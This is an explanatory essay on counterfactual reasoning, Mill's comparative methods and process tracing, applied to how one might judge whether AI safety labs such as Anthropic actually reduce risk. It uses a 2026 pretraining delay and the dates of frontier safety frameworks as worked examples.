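# Process tracing and counterfactual history as alternatives to comparing AI firms

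## What is a safety lab's counterfactual, and why do rival firms not supply it?

A safety lab is a company that builds frontier AI, the most capable models of its day, and says it exists partly to reduce the dangers of AI. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the clearest example. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave similar reasons when it was founded in 2015. Supporters of these companies believe they have made AI safer, and critics believe they have mostly made it arrive sooner. Both beliefs depend on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different.

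Historians and political scientists have long argued over such statements, because wars and revolutions, like AI companies, do not come in large matched samples. When comparing cases does not work, they examine more closely what happened within a single case. The best-known method is process tracing, which tests rival explanations of one outcome against evidence about the steps that led to it.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers, which a thief could copy) and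 to improve its alignment (roughly, how well its behaviour matches what people intend). No safety or security incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

The January start deserves praise as caution only if Anthropic would otherwise have started sooner. If its data centres would not have been ready before January anyway, the announcement made an ordinary schedule look cautious. Nothing in the public reporting suggests that this happened, but outsiders would see the same January start in either case.

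Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. A unit u, such as a patient, a plot of land or a company, has outcome Y(u, t) if it receives treatment t and Y(u, c) if it receives the alternative c. The effect of t on u is the difference, Y(u, t) − Y(u, c), but nobody can observe both terms. A child who spends a year in a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year in the old one. In Anthropic's case, t is its concern for safety and Y is the date on which pretraining starts. If the plan holds, Y(u, t) is January, but nobody can observe Y(u, c), the date Anthropic would have picked without that concern.

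Holland also insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The claim "Anthropic made AI safer" is therefore incomplete until the speaker says what the comparison is, and people who argue about the company tend to choose different comparisons.

### Three counterfactuals for one delay

Three of those ways matter most for judging a lab. A decision counterfactual describes what would have followed if the lab had made one dated decision differently. A motive counterfactual describes what the same lab would have done without its safety concern. An existence counterfactual describes how the industry would have developed if nobody had founded the lab. Each can lead to a different judgment of the six-week delay.

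Under the decision counterfactual, Anthropic starts pretraining in November and everything before that stays the same. The next model then probably arrives some weeks earlier, with less work behind its security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to that kind of work. If they use the time well, the delay lowers risk, whatever Anthropic's reason for it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Holding back a finished model is a separate decision from starting the next one late, and it has its own counterfactual.

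The company may deserve less credit under the motive counterfactual, because a firm with no interest in preventing catastrophes would still have reasons to wait. Its weights are among its most valuable property, and a rival who stole them would have its product. It may also want to improve its reputation. Nolan recounts that Anthropic's shares had started trading on the Nasdaq earlier that month, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the debut, and a coalition of critics had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. The delay also leaves the models Anthropic already sells unaffected, as Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so the immediate financial cost was small.

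The shares rose about 7% after the announcement, but that is weak evidence about motive, because the managers who chose the delay may have feared that the shares would fall. In a passage that Constantin quotes, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a purely commercial Anthropic would have been less willing to wait. If it would have waited anyway, the delay still does good, but that good can't be credited to the company's concern for safety.

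If the counterfactual removes Anthropic altogether, there is no Anthropic model to delay, and the six-week delay has to be weighed against everything the company has done to the pace of the field since 2021. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company run on Anthropic's principles makes the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without that company. He also concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and Nolan reports that some of them think it has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. If they are right, the delay slows a race that Anthropic helped speed up.

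So a single act can reduce risk without resulting from the lab's concern for safety or making up for the harm of the lab's existence. These three judgments are consistent because each rests on a different counterfactual. People go wrong when they infer one from another, for example by concluding from a useful delay that the world is better off with Anthropic in it, or from Anthropic's having sped up the field that its caution is insincere.

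A further problem with the motive counterfactual is that a lab's safety concern may not count as a cause under Holland's definition, which requires that a cause could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. "She did well on the exam because her teacher coached her" passes, since someone could have withheld the coaching. "She did well because she studied" is doubtful, because studying is voluntary and an experimenter cannot impose it. "She did well because she is a woman" fails, because being a woman is an attribute, and changing it would leave a different person. A lab's decision on a particular date resembles studying, but its safety concern seems closer to an attribute. By Amodei's account, many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its responsible practices, so an Anthropic without the concern might have employed different people.

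The solution is probably to imagine a smaller change. "Anthropic without its values" is too vague, whereas "the same executives, in October 2026, giving no weight to catastrophic risk when they set the training schedule" is at least a definite supposition. Holland's account of the dispute over smoking and lung cancer offers a parallel. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might only be a sign of a genetic difference between people. Part of the reply was that people can smoke more or less, and can stop. A lab's concern for safety can also grow or shrink, as its safety staff gain or lose members, money and the power to delay a launch.

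The choice of counterfactual is only partly a factual matter. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) gives the example of governments that sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. The companies could answer that smokers die early and so save the health service money. Courts have usually refused to hear this argument, and as a matter of policy they compare the actual world with one in which people live just as long but in better health. With AI labs, too, the right comparison depends on what the judgment is for. A donor deciding whether to fund another safety lab needs the existence counterfactual, while a regulator deciding whether to trust this lab's next promise has more use for the motive counterfactual.

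### Rival firms as stand-ins

The obvious substitute for the missing outcome is another company's behavior. If a rival less concerned about safety trained straight through the winter, its schedule might seem to show what Anthropic would have done without its own concern. Inferring a cause from the similarities and differences between cases, here firms, is called cross-case comparison. The classic rules for doing this are John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century methods.

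Comparing AI companies assumes what Holland calls unit homogeneity, which means that two units would respond alike to the same treatment. Laboratory scientists make this plausible by preparing samples to match in every respect that seems relevant, but nobody has matched AI companies this way. Comparing a lab with its own past instead requires assuming that its response does not depend on the date and is not affected by its earlier experience. Anthropic's growth from a small group of researchers to a listed company in about six years makes these assumptions doubtful.

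Statisticians usually give up on estimating the effect on a single unit and instead estimate an average effect over many, ideally with treatments assigned at random. But only about half a dozen firms work at the frontier, so one unusual firm can greatly change any average, and no one assigned their founders' motives at random. Holland warned that even an accurate average may be irrelevant to the one unit of interest if the effect varies a great deal from unit to unit.

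The firms also differ in many respects at once, so comparisons between them are confounded. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate confounding with a doctor who gives one of two treatments mainly to sicker patients, so that the two groups fare differently even if the treatments are equally good. Google DeepMind can draw on the profits of a search business, while Anthropic depends on selling its models and raising money, so a difference in how fast they release models might mainly reflect their finances rather than their concern for safety.

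Another problem is interference, where one firm's conduct changes another's, so neither shows what the other would have done alone. Anthropic's strategy depends on this. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is a plan to make rivals adopt good practices, partly through recruitment. When new hires chose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is an interested party describing his own success, but if his account is even partly true, a rival's present behaviour already reflects some of Anthropic's influence and cannot represent a world without Anthropic.

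Labs also act on fear of the opposite reaction. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports Amodei saying that Anthropic had an early Claude model in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race.

A lab's influence on its rivals, known as interference, can make a comparison between them understate or overstate the lab's effect on safety. If rivals copy the lab's precautions, the gap between them closes and the lab seems to have changed nothing. But the gap widens if rivals cut corners to keep up, and the lab then looks careful partly because of the pressure it put on them.

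### The cause of one outcome

Comparison would work much better if there were hundreds of independent AI companies, but it would still answer a somewhat different question from the one people ask about Anthropic's delay. Dawid and Musio illustrate the difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to establish that Lipitor can cause diabetes and, separately, that it had caused theirs. Statisticians call the general inquiry "effects of causes" and the individual one "causes of effects". The court found the general claim arguable only for the highest dose, and found that neither of the two women whose cases it examined closely had established the individual claim.

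Whether concern for safety makes AI companies slower is a question about the effects of causes, while whether it delayed a particular model is a harder question, about the causes of effects. Dawid and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary large, well-run trial in which 30% of headaches go within half an hour after aspirin and 12% go without it. Those figures are all Ann needs to decide whether to take an aspirin, but if she takes one and her headache goes, they don't settle whether the aspirin cured it.

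Of 100 people like Ann, 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 would recover without it, but the trial can't show how many people belong to both groups. If all 12 are among the 30, aspirin made the difference for the other 18, or 60% of those who took it and recovered. If none of the 12 are among the 30, which would be odd but is consistent with the figures, aspirin made the difference for all 30. So the probability that aspirin cured Ann is between 60% and 100%, and a bigger trial of the same kind would not narrow that range. There is no such trial for AI labs, so we don't have even the equivalents of the 30 and the 12.

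Scholars disagree about how discouraging this is. Holland thought that statistics should concentrate on the effects of causes. Mahoney and Goertz (2006), in *A Tale of Two Cultures*, defend the other tradition, in which political scientists start with an outcome such as the First World War and work backward to its causes. They recall that the physicist Richard Feynman, testifying before Congress, did not think it unscientific to ask why the space shuttle Challenger exploded. Dawid and Musio take a middle position, holding that questions about individual causes require counterfactuals and that the answers remain partly arbitrary, but that more information about the case can make them less so.

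That further information is within-case evidence, which is evidence about the sequence of events, reasons and choices inside one case. A single case can contain many observations. *Experimental reasoning in process tracing* (López and Bowers, 2025) treats the French Revolution as one case and counts a speech by Robespierre, or the royal accounts published in 1781, as observations within it. The fundamental problem remains, because researchers can't observe a France in which the accounts stayed secret, however much evidence they collect. But some observations would be very unlikely without a particular cause, and researchers can try to assess how unlikely.

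Can documents, dated decisions and stated reasons provide evidence about a safety lab that comparison with its rivals cannot? For Anthropic's delay, an internal plan from October with a November start date would be strong evidence against the idea that January had always been the schedule. Minutes in which engineers said they were ready and the security team objected would be evidence about motive, as would a memo about how investors might react. A public essay by the chief executive of a newly listed company is weaker evidence, because its readers include investors, lawmakers and critics whom the company has reason to impress.

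## What can comparing a handful of firms show?

Most public arguments about safety labs are comparisons. For example, Anthropic published a policy for handling dangerous models before its rivals did, and its supporters infer that its concern for safety was the reason. Such inferences rely on methods for finding causes that Mill set out in *A System of Logic* (1843), where he also argued that none of them works on politics or society.

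John Stuart Mill thought most highly of the method of difference, which compares two cases alike in every circumstance but one. If the outcome occurs only in the case with that circumstance, the circumstance is the cause or a necessary part of it. For example, when an experimenter plunges a healthy bird into carbonic acid gas and it suffocates at once, the gas must have killed it, because nothing else had time to change. The method of agreement compares cases that share the outcome and only one earlier circumstance, which it treats as the cause. The indirect method of difference applies agreement twice. The cases with the outcome must share only the presence of some circumstance, and the cases without the outcome must share only the absence of that circumstance.

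In the method of residues, researchers subtract from an outcome whatever the known causes explain and attribute the rest to the remaining causes. They use the method of concomitant variations when they can't remove a suspected cause, and check whether the outcome changes whenever that cause does. For example, they can't remove the moon, but they can observe that the time and place of high tide shift with its position.

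Mill's test case was whether tariffs make a nation rich. The method of difference would require two nations with the same resources, people, habits and laws, one of which had higher tariffs. Mill thought such a pair impossible even in principle, because nations alike in everything except commercial policy "would agree also in that". A nation's tariffs come from its interests and opinions, and those affect its wealth in other ways too. Likewise, two AI labs with the same staff, investors, customers and history would probably take the same view of safety.

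The method of agreement fails because wealth has many causes. Suppose circumstances A, B and C come before an outcome in one case, and A, D and E come before it in another. A is the only common factor, but Mill pointed out that C may have produced the outcome in the first case and E in the second, while A had no effect. Two such cases give only a slight probability that A is the cause. A long and varied series of cases would make it much more probable, but there are too few frontier AI companies to provide one.

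The methods of residues and concomitant variations do no better. The method of residues can credit safety concern with the rest of a launch delay only if we already know how much delay chips, staffing and money each cause. The method of concomitant variations may show that a lab's launches slow down as its safety team grows, but the lab's models, customers and legal department will have grown in the same years and could also explain the slowdown.

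Social scientists adopted Mill's methods anyway. According to *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* (2025), few had heard of them in 1970, but within a decade the methods of agreement and difference were part of the standard toolkit.

### Five firms and their safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are a convenient test case for comparing firms, because anyone can see whether and when a company published one. In its framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what safeguards it will require if it finds them. The table describes five companies as they were when each published its first framework, except that the column on weights covers the two years before that date.

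| Company | Founded on safety grounds | Part of a large technology company | Founded after 2020 | Released a flagship model's weights | First framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | no | yes | no | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | yes | no | no | no | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | no | yes | no | no | May 2024 |
| Meta | no | yes | no | yes | February 2025 |
| xAI | no | no | yes | yes | February 2025 (draft) |

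Suppose we want to explain why some companies published in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI did, and of the conditions compared, they share three. Their founders cited safety, they were independent, and they kept their weights private. But xAI was also independent and published late, so independence wasn't enough. Neither was keeping weights private, since Google DeepMind did so for its flagship models and still didn't publish in 2023. Founding on safety grounds is the only single condition that separates the early firms from the late ones, so by the indirect method of difference, it is the explanation.

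The result depends on the cut-off for "early", and moving it by less than five months changes the apparent cause from the founders' mission to the release policy. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks. If "early" means before that promise, Google DeepMind counts as early by four days, and the release of weights becomes the condition that separates the groups. Google DeepMind and Meta differ in no other column, so on paper they satisfy the direct method of difference. The release policy is also a plausible cause, because a framework commits a company to holding back or restricting a dangerous model, and a company that gives its weights away can't recall them. But the two companies also differ in ways the table leaves out.

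Four yes-or-no conditions give 16 possible kinds of company, so with only five companies, at least eleven kinds have no example. Testing one condition directly requires two companies that differ only in that condition, and testing all four this way requires at least five companies with the right combinations of features. Of the ten pairs among the actual five companies, only two differ in a single condition. Anthropic and OpenAI differ in when they began, and Google DeepMind and Meta differ in whether they released weights. No pair isolates founding on safety grounds, which is the condition people argue about.

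Both readings of the table also assume that each company chose its date independently. OpenAI published three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind five months after OpenAI. If they were copying Anthropic, as its "race to the top" is meant to encourage, their dates partly reflect Anthropic's effect, which is a case of interference. Dubach (2026) observes in *Two Anthropics* that the OpenAI and DeepMind frameworks resemble Anthropic's in structure, but that similar regulatory pressure could explain the resemblance without any copying.

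Governments were certainly pressing companies to publish safety policies. The British government asked leading AI companies to publish theirs before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Seoul promise then set the Paris summit of February 2025 as a deadline, and Meta and xAI both published that month. Companies imitating a leader should publish at various intervals after it, while companies responding to government pressure should publish around the summits. The five dates fit either pattern. Because all five companies faced government pressure, it can't by itself explain why Anthropic was first, though it may be most of the reason Meta published at all.

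### The case against small comparisons, and the replies

In *Small N's and big conclusions*, Lieberson (1991) objected that applying the methods of agreement and difference to a few cases requires four assumptions. Causes must be deterministic, so that they always produce their effects. The outcome must have only one cause. Causes must not interact, meaning that no cause matters only in the presence of another. The researcher must have measured everything without error. Lieberson considered these assumptions unrealistic for most social processes.

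They are unrealistic for the five companies as well. OpenAI published in the second half of December 2023. If its framework had come out two weeks later, one safety lab would have failed to publish in 2023, and a researcher looking for a cause that always works would have ruled out the safety mission. Safety labs could easily still tend to publish sooner despite one late document, but the method can't account for tendencies.

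How each company is classified is also open to dispute. DeepMind's founders also worried about the dangers of AI, and when they sold the company to Google in 2014 they asked for an ethics board. If DeepMind's entry for founders' mission is changed from "no" to "yes", that factor no longer separates the companies that published in 2023 from the rest. It is also debatable whether OpenAI was independent of Microsoft, its largest investor, and whether a draft from xAI should count as a framework.

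Allowing causes to interact weakens the comparison most. Neither independence nor private weights alone fits all five companies, but the combination does, because only Anthropic and OpenAI had both. The combination might matter for commercial reasons, since an independent company that depends on selling access to a closed model needs to reassure customers and governments and has no parent company's reputation to rely on. So we can't tell from the table whether Anthropic published early because of its mission or because of its business, which is the question behind the motive counterfactual.

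Jukka Savolainen answered Lieberson in 1994 with a defence of Mill's methods. A more modest defence is that comparison can rule out explanations. Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, argue that one or two cases may be enough to rule out a claim that a cause is necessary or sufficient. India and Costa Rica became democracies while poor, so wealth can't explain democracy there, even though the two are correlated worldwide. Similarly, xAI's late draft refutes the claim that independence is enough to make a company publish early.

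Confirming a cause takes more cases, though perhaps not many more. Mahoney and Terrie cite a calculation in which five cases give 95% confidence that a cause is necessary. Five can be enough because, if each case had an even chance of fitting by luck, all five would fit only once in 32 tries. But only two companies published in 2023, and two would both fit by luck once in four tries. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, and companies that copy one another are not independent.

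The best-known study built on Mill's methods is Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979). Skocpol compared France, Russia and China, which had social revolutions, with England, Prussia (later Germany) and Japan, which did not. She traced the revolutions to foreign pressure that broke the state, combined with rural conditions that let peasants revolt. She believed she was using both the method of agreement and the method of difference. Sekhon argues in *Quality Meets Quantity* that she was at best using agreement twice, because nobody could remove the foreign pressure on Russia and leave the rest of Russia as it was.

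Another political scientist, Barbara Geddes, challenged the link between foreign threat and revolution. Sekhon finds her evidence compelling against the claim that threat is necessary or sufficient for revolution, but shows that the same data support the weaker claim that threat makes revolution more likely. Even that does not show whether revolution in Russia would have been less likely without the pressures it faced.

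Mahoney and Terrie defend studies like Skocpol's by arguing that they rarely rely on comparison alone. Comparison rules out some candidate causes, and process tracing then tests the rest. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that comparing three or six cases can't identify the cause by itself.

### More combinations, more cases

The sociologist Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis to study causes that work in combination and outcomes that can come about in more than one way. The researcher lists every combination of conditions and marks those whose cases have the outcome. When two marked combinations differ in a single condition, the researcher drops that condition as irrelevant. Of the conditions compared, Anthropic and OpenAI differ only in founding date, so the researcher drops it. The remaining combination describes an independent company that keeps its weights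 private and has founders who cited safety.

Any shorter answer requires guesses about companies that don't exist. Eight of the sixteen combinations include founding on safety grounds, and only two of those describe real companies. A researcher who calls the safety mission sufficient must assume that the other six kinds of company would also have published in 2023. The commercial explanation, that independence and private weights are sufficient, requires only two such guesses, but that is a poor reason to believe it.

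More cases would fill more of the empty combinations. But Ragin writes in *The Challenge of Small (and Medium) N Research* that a medium number of cases is hard to study, partly because it is difficult to know each one in depth and to keep track of the pairs, which number N(N − 1)/2. Five companies make 10 pairs, and fifty would make 1,225. Adding the other firms that signed the Seoul promise would help a little, but many of them are not at the frontier, and they all accepted the same deadline on the same day.

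Even if two firms matched on every listed condition, the difference between their outcomes might not be the effect of the safety concern. In *Beyond Mill*, Seawright states the problem using the two outcomes that Holland distinguished. Call the safety lab 1 and its rival 2, and write Y for the outcome, t for having the safety concern and c for lacking it. The concern's effect on the safety lab is Y(1, t) − Y(1, c), but we observe Y(1, t) − Y(2, c). The two are equal only if Y(2, c) = Y(1, c), meaning that the rival did exactly what the safety lab would have done without its concern.

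Anthropic published 17 months before Meta, but the two dates alone don't show how much of that gap is due to the concern. Suppose Anthropic without the concern would have published in May 2024 to please its customers. The concern would then account for eight of the 17 months, and other differences between the companies would account for the remaining nine.

Seawright argues that assuming the other differences between cases are too small to matter persuades only people who already believe the suspected cause is the biggest one. His example is two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard, who are alike in wealth, politics and some of their social circle. Koch has been more open about his politics, perhaps because Menard owns a chain of shops that customers could boycott. But they also differ in upbringing, city and friends, and even twin billionaires would differ in something.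 Seawright still values comparison for sharpening concepts and suggesting where a cause might operate. Historians who lack a matched case sometimes imagine one by changing a single small fact. Levy (2015) discusses these "minimal rewrite" counterfactuals in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, and they are in effect a method of difference carried out in thought.

### One firm before and after a change

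A safety lab's closest real match may be the same lab at an earlier date. Comparing Anthropic with its own past holds its founders and origins fixed, which comparing it with Meta cannot do.

But much else about the company changed. By Dubach's account, Anthropic's revenue grew from $100 million in 2023 to an annual rate of about $10 billion in late 2025, and its staff grew from a few hundred to roughly 2,500 in two years. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026, and by March it was in court against the US Department of Defense over limits on the military use of its models. A critic who sees Anthropic loosen a safety commitment over this period may blame fading concern, while a defender may blame competition, political pressure or the demands of running a much larger company. Comparing the two dates doesn't favor either explanation.

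Mill wrote that even if we could experiment on societies, some important circumstance would change before we learned the result. Measuring the result sooner reduces this problem, but a safety policy may take years to show its effects.

Another fix is to subtract the change in a rival over the same period. Suppose Anthropic lengthened its testing before release by six weeks after adopting a new policy, while OpenAI lengthened its own by four. The policy's estimated effect would be two weeks. This works only if both companies would have changed by the same amount without the policy, and if OpenAI was not reacting to Anthropic. If OpenAI added its four weeks to keep up, subtracting them removes part of the policy's effect.

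Comparing one firm before and after a change can also mislead. In October 2023 OpenAI announced a Preparedness team and gave it the job of writing a safety framework. In November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days under a largely new board. OpenAI published its first such framework in December. A reader who simply compared before and after would credit the new board, although the work was under way before the board changed.

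## How does process tracing find causes in a single case?

The date of OpenAI's Preparedness announcement is enough to refute the idea that its new board started the work on the safety framework, without studying any other company. Political scientists call such a fact a causal-process observation, a piece of information about the context, sequence or workings of a single case. A table that lists the same few facts about five companies contains data-set observations, which have to be comparable across companies. Causal-process observations don't, so they can be as different as a diary entry, a purchase order and the date of a phone call.

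Process tracing tests explanations against observations like these. Bennett and Checkel write in *Process Tracing* that the term comes from cognitive psychology, where around 1970 it meant techniques for studying the intermediate steps in a person's thinking. Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, borrowed it in 1979 to describe the use of evidence from within a historical case. George and Andrew Bennett later explained the idea with a row of fifty dominoes. Someone finds them lying flat and wants to know whether the first one knocked over the rest, or whether the wind or a bump of the table did it. To find out, they need evidence of what happened in between, such as whether anyone heard the dominoes fall one after another and which way they lie.

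Bennett and Checkel admit that the domino image is flawed, because a domino only passes on the push it receives, while historical events often add effects of their own. For example, a safety review may begin because of one alarming test result and then last an extra month because the reviewers find an unrelated fault.

### Setting up the inquiry

Suppose a lab planned to release a model on 1 March but released it on 1 July. The lab, the model and the documents described below are invented.

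An investigator begins by stating the outcome exactly. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, suggests four questions for any explanation of a single outcome: whether the outcome occurred, whether the supposed causes occurred, whether they produced the outcome, and how to eliminate rival explanations. The first question matters here because, if 1 March was only a date the sales team hoped for, there was no four-month delay to explain.

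The researcher next writes each rival explanation as a chain of steps and works out what evidence each step would have left. Bennett and Checkel advise researchers to consider a wide range of explanations, including those that journalists and participants give, and to be equally tough on all of them. They also want the predictions to specify who should have known, said and done what, and when.

| Explanation | Steps leading to the delay | What they should leave behind |
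|---|---|---|
| Safety concern | Testers find that the model gives dangerous help with pathogens; executives hear of it and postpone the release; engineers build a safeguard | A test report older than the postponement; a July model that differs from the March version in its safeguards |
| Unfinished product | Trial customers get poor results; the product team asks for more time; engineers retrain the model | Customer complaints; better scores on ordinary tasks in July |
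| Compute shortage | Planners find that the lab has too few chips to serve its customers; executives wait for a new data centre | Capacity forecasts; a nearly unchanged model, released soon after the centre opens |
| Legal risk | Lawyers warn against a release while a lawsuit is pending; executives wait for the ruling | Legal advice; a release soon after the ruling |

Missing evidence needs as much thought as the evidence that turns up. Bennett and Checkel compare an easy search to feeling for change in your pocket, where finding nothing is good evidence that nothing is there. A lab could hardly run its data centres without capacity forecasts, so if the forecasts show no shortage, or if nobody ever made any, the compute explanation becomes doubtful. Failing to find a legal memo is weaker evidence that none exists, because lawyers keep their advice confidential.

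Researchers can stop collecting one kind of evidence when more of it is unlikely to change the conclusion. For example, someone checking whether an animal is a duck learns little more from hearing a thousand quacks than from a few, and would learn more by watching how it walks.

Investigators often think of a new explanation halfway through. They can test it on the same case if they use evidence other than what suggested it. A better safeguard is to predict the contents of documents that are still closed. Jeffrey Checkel did this when studying how officials in international organisations change their views. He used interviews and the available papers to write down what he expected classified minutes to show, and their later release confirmed it. Someone studying an AI lab could do the same before a court unseals its emails.

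### The four tests

Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, sorted evidence in 1997 by two properties. Evidence is certain if the hypothesis firmly predicts it, and unique if no other hypothesis does. Bennett restated these properties as whether passing a test is necessary or sufficient for accepting a hypothesis. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) arranged the resulting four tests in a table that researchers still use. A simplified version appears below.

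| Test | Is passing necessary? | Is passing sufficient? | If the hypothesis passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | no | no | slightly stronger | slightly weaker |
| Hoop | yes | no | still possible | eliminated |
| Smoking gun | no | yes | confirmed | somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive | yes | yes | confirmed, and rivals eliminated | eliminated |

Van Evera's examples come from crime. A murderer must have been in the state on the day of the murder, so a suspect who was elsewhere fails a hoop test, but thousands of innocent people pass it. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun just after the shot is almost certainly guilty, but a suspect who wasn't seen with one could still be guilty, because murderers try to avoid being seen. Bank camera footage of the robbers' faces is doubly decisive, because it can be used both to identify the robbers and to rule out other suspects.

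Collier works through the tests using "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head. The obvious suspect is Fitzroy Simpson, who had been lurking around the stable looking for betting tips.

Straker was carrying a bill for expensive women's clothes that his wife knew nothing about. The bill is a straw in the wind because it suggests an affair and money trouble, and so a motive for making the horse lose. The dog did nothing in the night, which is another straw in the wind because it suggests that the dog knew the visitor.

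Simpson carried a possible murder weapon, so he passes one hoop test and remains a suspect. But someone had drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton, and only a member of Straker's household could have put curry on the menu. The curry eliminates Simpson and is also a smoking gun for the hypothesis that the plot began in Straker's house, so a single clue can be a different kind of test for each hypothesis.

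An odd surgical knife found with Straker is harder to classify. It is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if it is so unusual that nobody would carry it innocently, but only a straw in the wind if it is a little unusual. Collier uses the knife to show that the classification depends on what the investigator already knows and assumes.

Holmes cannot identify the killer from any single clue. He rules out Simpson and also Straker himself, who could not have struck himself such a blow. Several weaker clues then suggest that the horse kicked Straker when he tried to injure it. Collier counts the combined evidence as doubly decisive, but it is decisive only because the list of suspects was complete. An investigator who never thought of the horse could have ruled out all but one of the other suspects and blamed the one who remained.

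Mahoney adds that hoop tests and smoking-gun tests vary in strength. Passing a hoop test supports a hypothesis more when few cases could pass it. In his example, Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argued that women in the Indian state of Kerala had unusually high status. If so, many women there should be literate and live long lives. Few poor regions met that condition, so Kerala's passing was strong evidence for the claim. Failing a smoking-gun test counts against a hypothesis more when the evidence it looks for is common. Widespread severe undernutrition would have proved that people in Kerala ate too little. It was common elsewhere in India, so its rarity in Kerala was strong evidence against that hypothesis.

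### Four documents about one delay

For the delayed release, a straw in the wind might be a February email in which a safety researcher worries about the model's answers on pathogens. It fits the safety explanation, but safety researchers may send such emails before every launch. A lab could also postpone a release for safety reasons without anyone writing this email.

The timing of the pathogen test report provides a hoop test, because executives can't act on a result they haven't heard about. If they moved the release date on 10 February and got the report on 20 February, with no earlier warning, the safety explanation fails in the form given above. If they got the report on 5 February, the explanation passes, but rival explanations may pass too. The test is more demanding if alarming reports are rare than if one arrives before each release.

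A private message from the chief executive ordering the head of product to hold the release until the safeguard works would be a smoking gun. It would be very hard to explain unless safety was a reason for the delay. Not finding such a message would mean little, since executives give many orders aloud.

A doubly decisive document is harder to imagine, but a release form could be one. Suppose that a lab cannot release a model until the product, computing, legal and safety departments have all signed the form, and that each signs as soon as its own work is done. If the other three had signed by 1 March and safety signed on 30 June, safety was the only remaining obstacle for those four months. If safety signed in February and computing in June, safety did not hold up the release. The form is this decisive only because of the rule that each department signs when it finishes. If staff sometimes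 fill in the dates afterwards, the form is just another straw in the wind.

### How one case can separate rival explanations

With five companies and four suspected causes, most of the useful comparisons can't be made because no real company provides them. This is less of a problem within a single case, because each explanation predicts several different things about it. The compute explanation, for example, makes predictions about forecasts, chip orders, the opening of a data centre and the contents of the July model. A single document can therefore rule out a suspected cause, whereas a sixth company would add only one more case to compare.

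The 1898 Fashoda crisis, a confrontation between Britain and France on the upper Nile, shows how process tracing works. Christopher Layne attributed France's retreat to Britain's greater military power. Kenneth Schultz pointed out that France had been weaker all along but had still challenged Britain while British resolve was unclear. He argued that France gave way once Britain's government and opposition had both backed the use of force and French politicians were openly divided. Bennett and Checkel find Schultz's explanation more convincing because it accounts for the timing as well as the result. Both explanations predict a French retreat, so a researcher could not choose between them using a table that recorded only who won.

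Weak evidence can add up too. Mahoney notes that a false hypothesis may pass one straw-in-the-wind test by chance but is unlikely to pass many. This holds only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If ten employees repeat what the chief executive told them at a staff meeting, their accounts all come from one source.

A deeper objection is that well-documented steps may not be causes. Wang (2026) discusses Rosa Runhardt's version of this objection in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*. A study of the Second Chechen War had found that the arrival of foreign fighters was followed by schools and training camps, and then by more radical tactics such as suicide bombing. Runhardt replied that proving the camps existed does not rule out that the bombings would have happened without them. She recommended comparing the war with similar conflicts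 that had no foreign fighters, but this brings back the difficulty of finding cases that match.

According to Wang, different causes tend to leave different marks on an outcome. Wang's main example is Vesla Weaver's study of the harsh crime laws that the US Congress passed in the late 1960s. One explanation for these laws is that crime was rising, and another is that white voters resented the civil rights movement. Weaver's own explanation is that conservative politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights took up the issue of crime as a new way to continue that fight.

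The details of the laws help to separate these explanations. Property crime was rising fastest, yet many of the bills were about riots. Conservatives also redirected a large police funding programme from cities to state governments, a change too technical for angry voters to have demanded. Crime had been rising for nearly a decade before it became a political cause, and it ranked low among the public's worries until 1966, after the first proposals. Most of the legislators who pushed for the laws had defended segregation.

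Wang calls this a partial solution, and it depends on background assumptions, such as how much ordinary voters know about federal grants. Still, it lets someone investigating a delayed release examine the model itself as well as memos. If the July version differs from the March version only in refusing questions about pathogens, a compute shortage can't explain the change, though it could still explain some of the delay.

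### What the tests borrow from other cases

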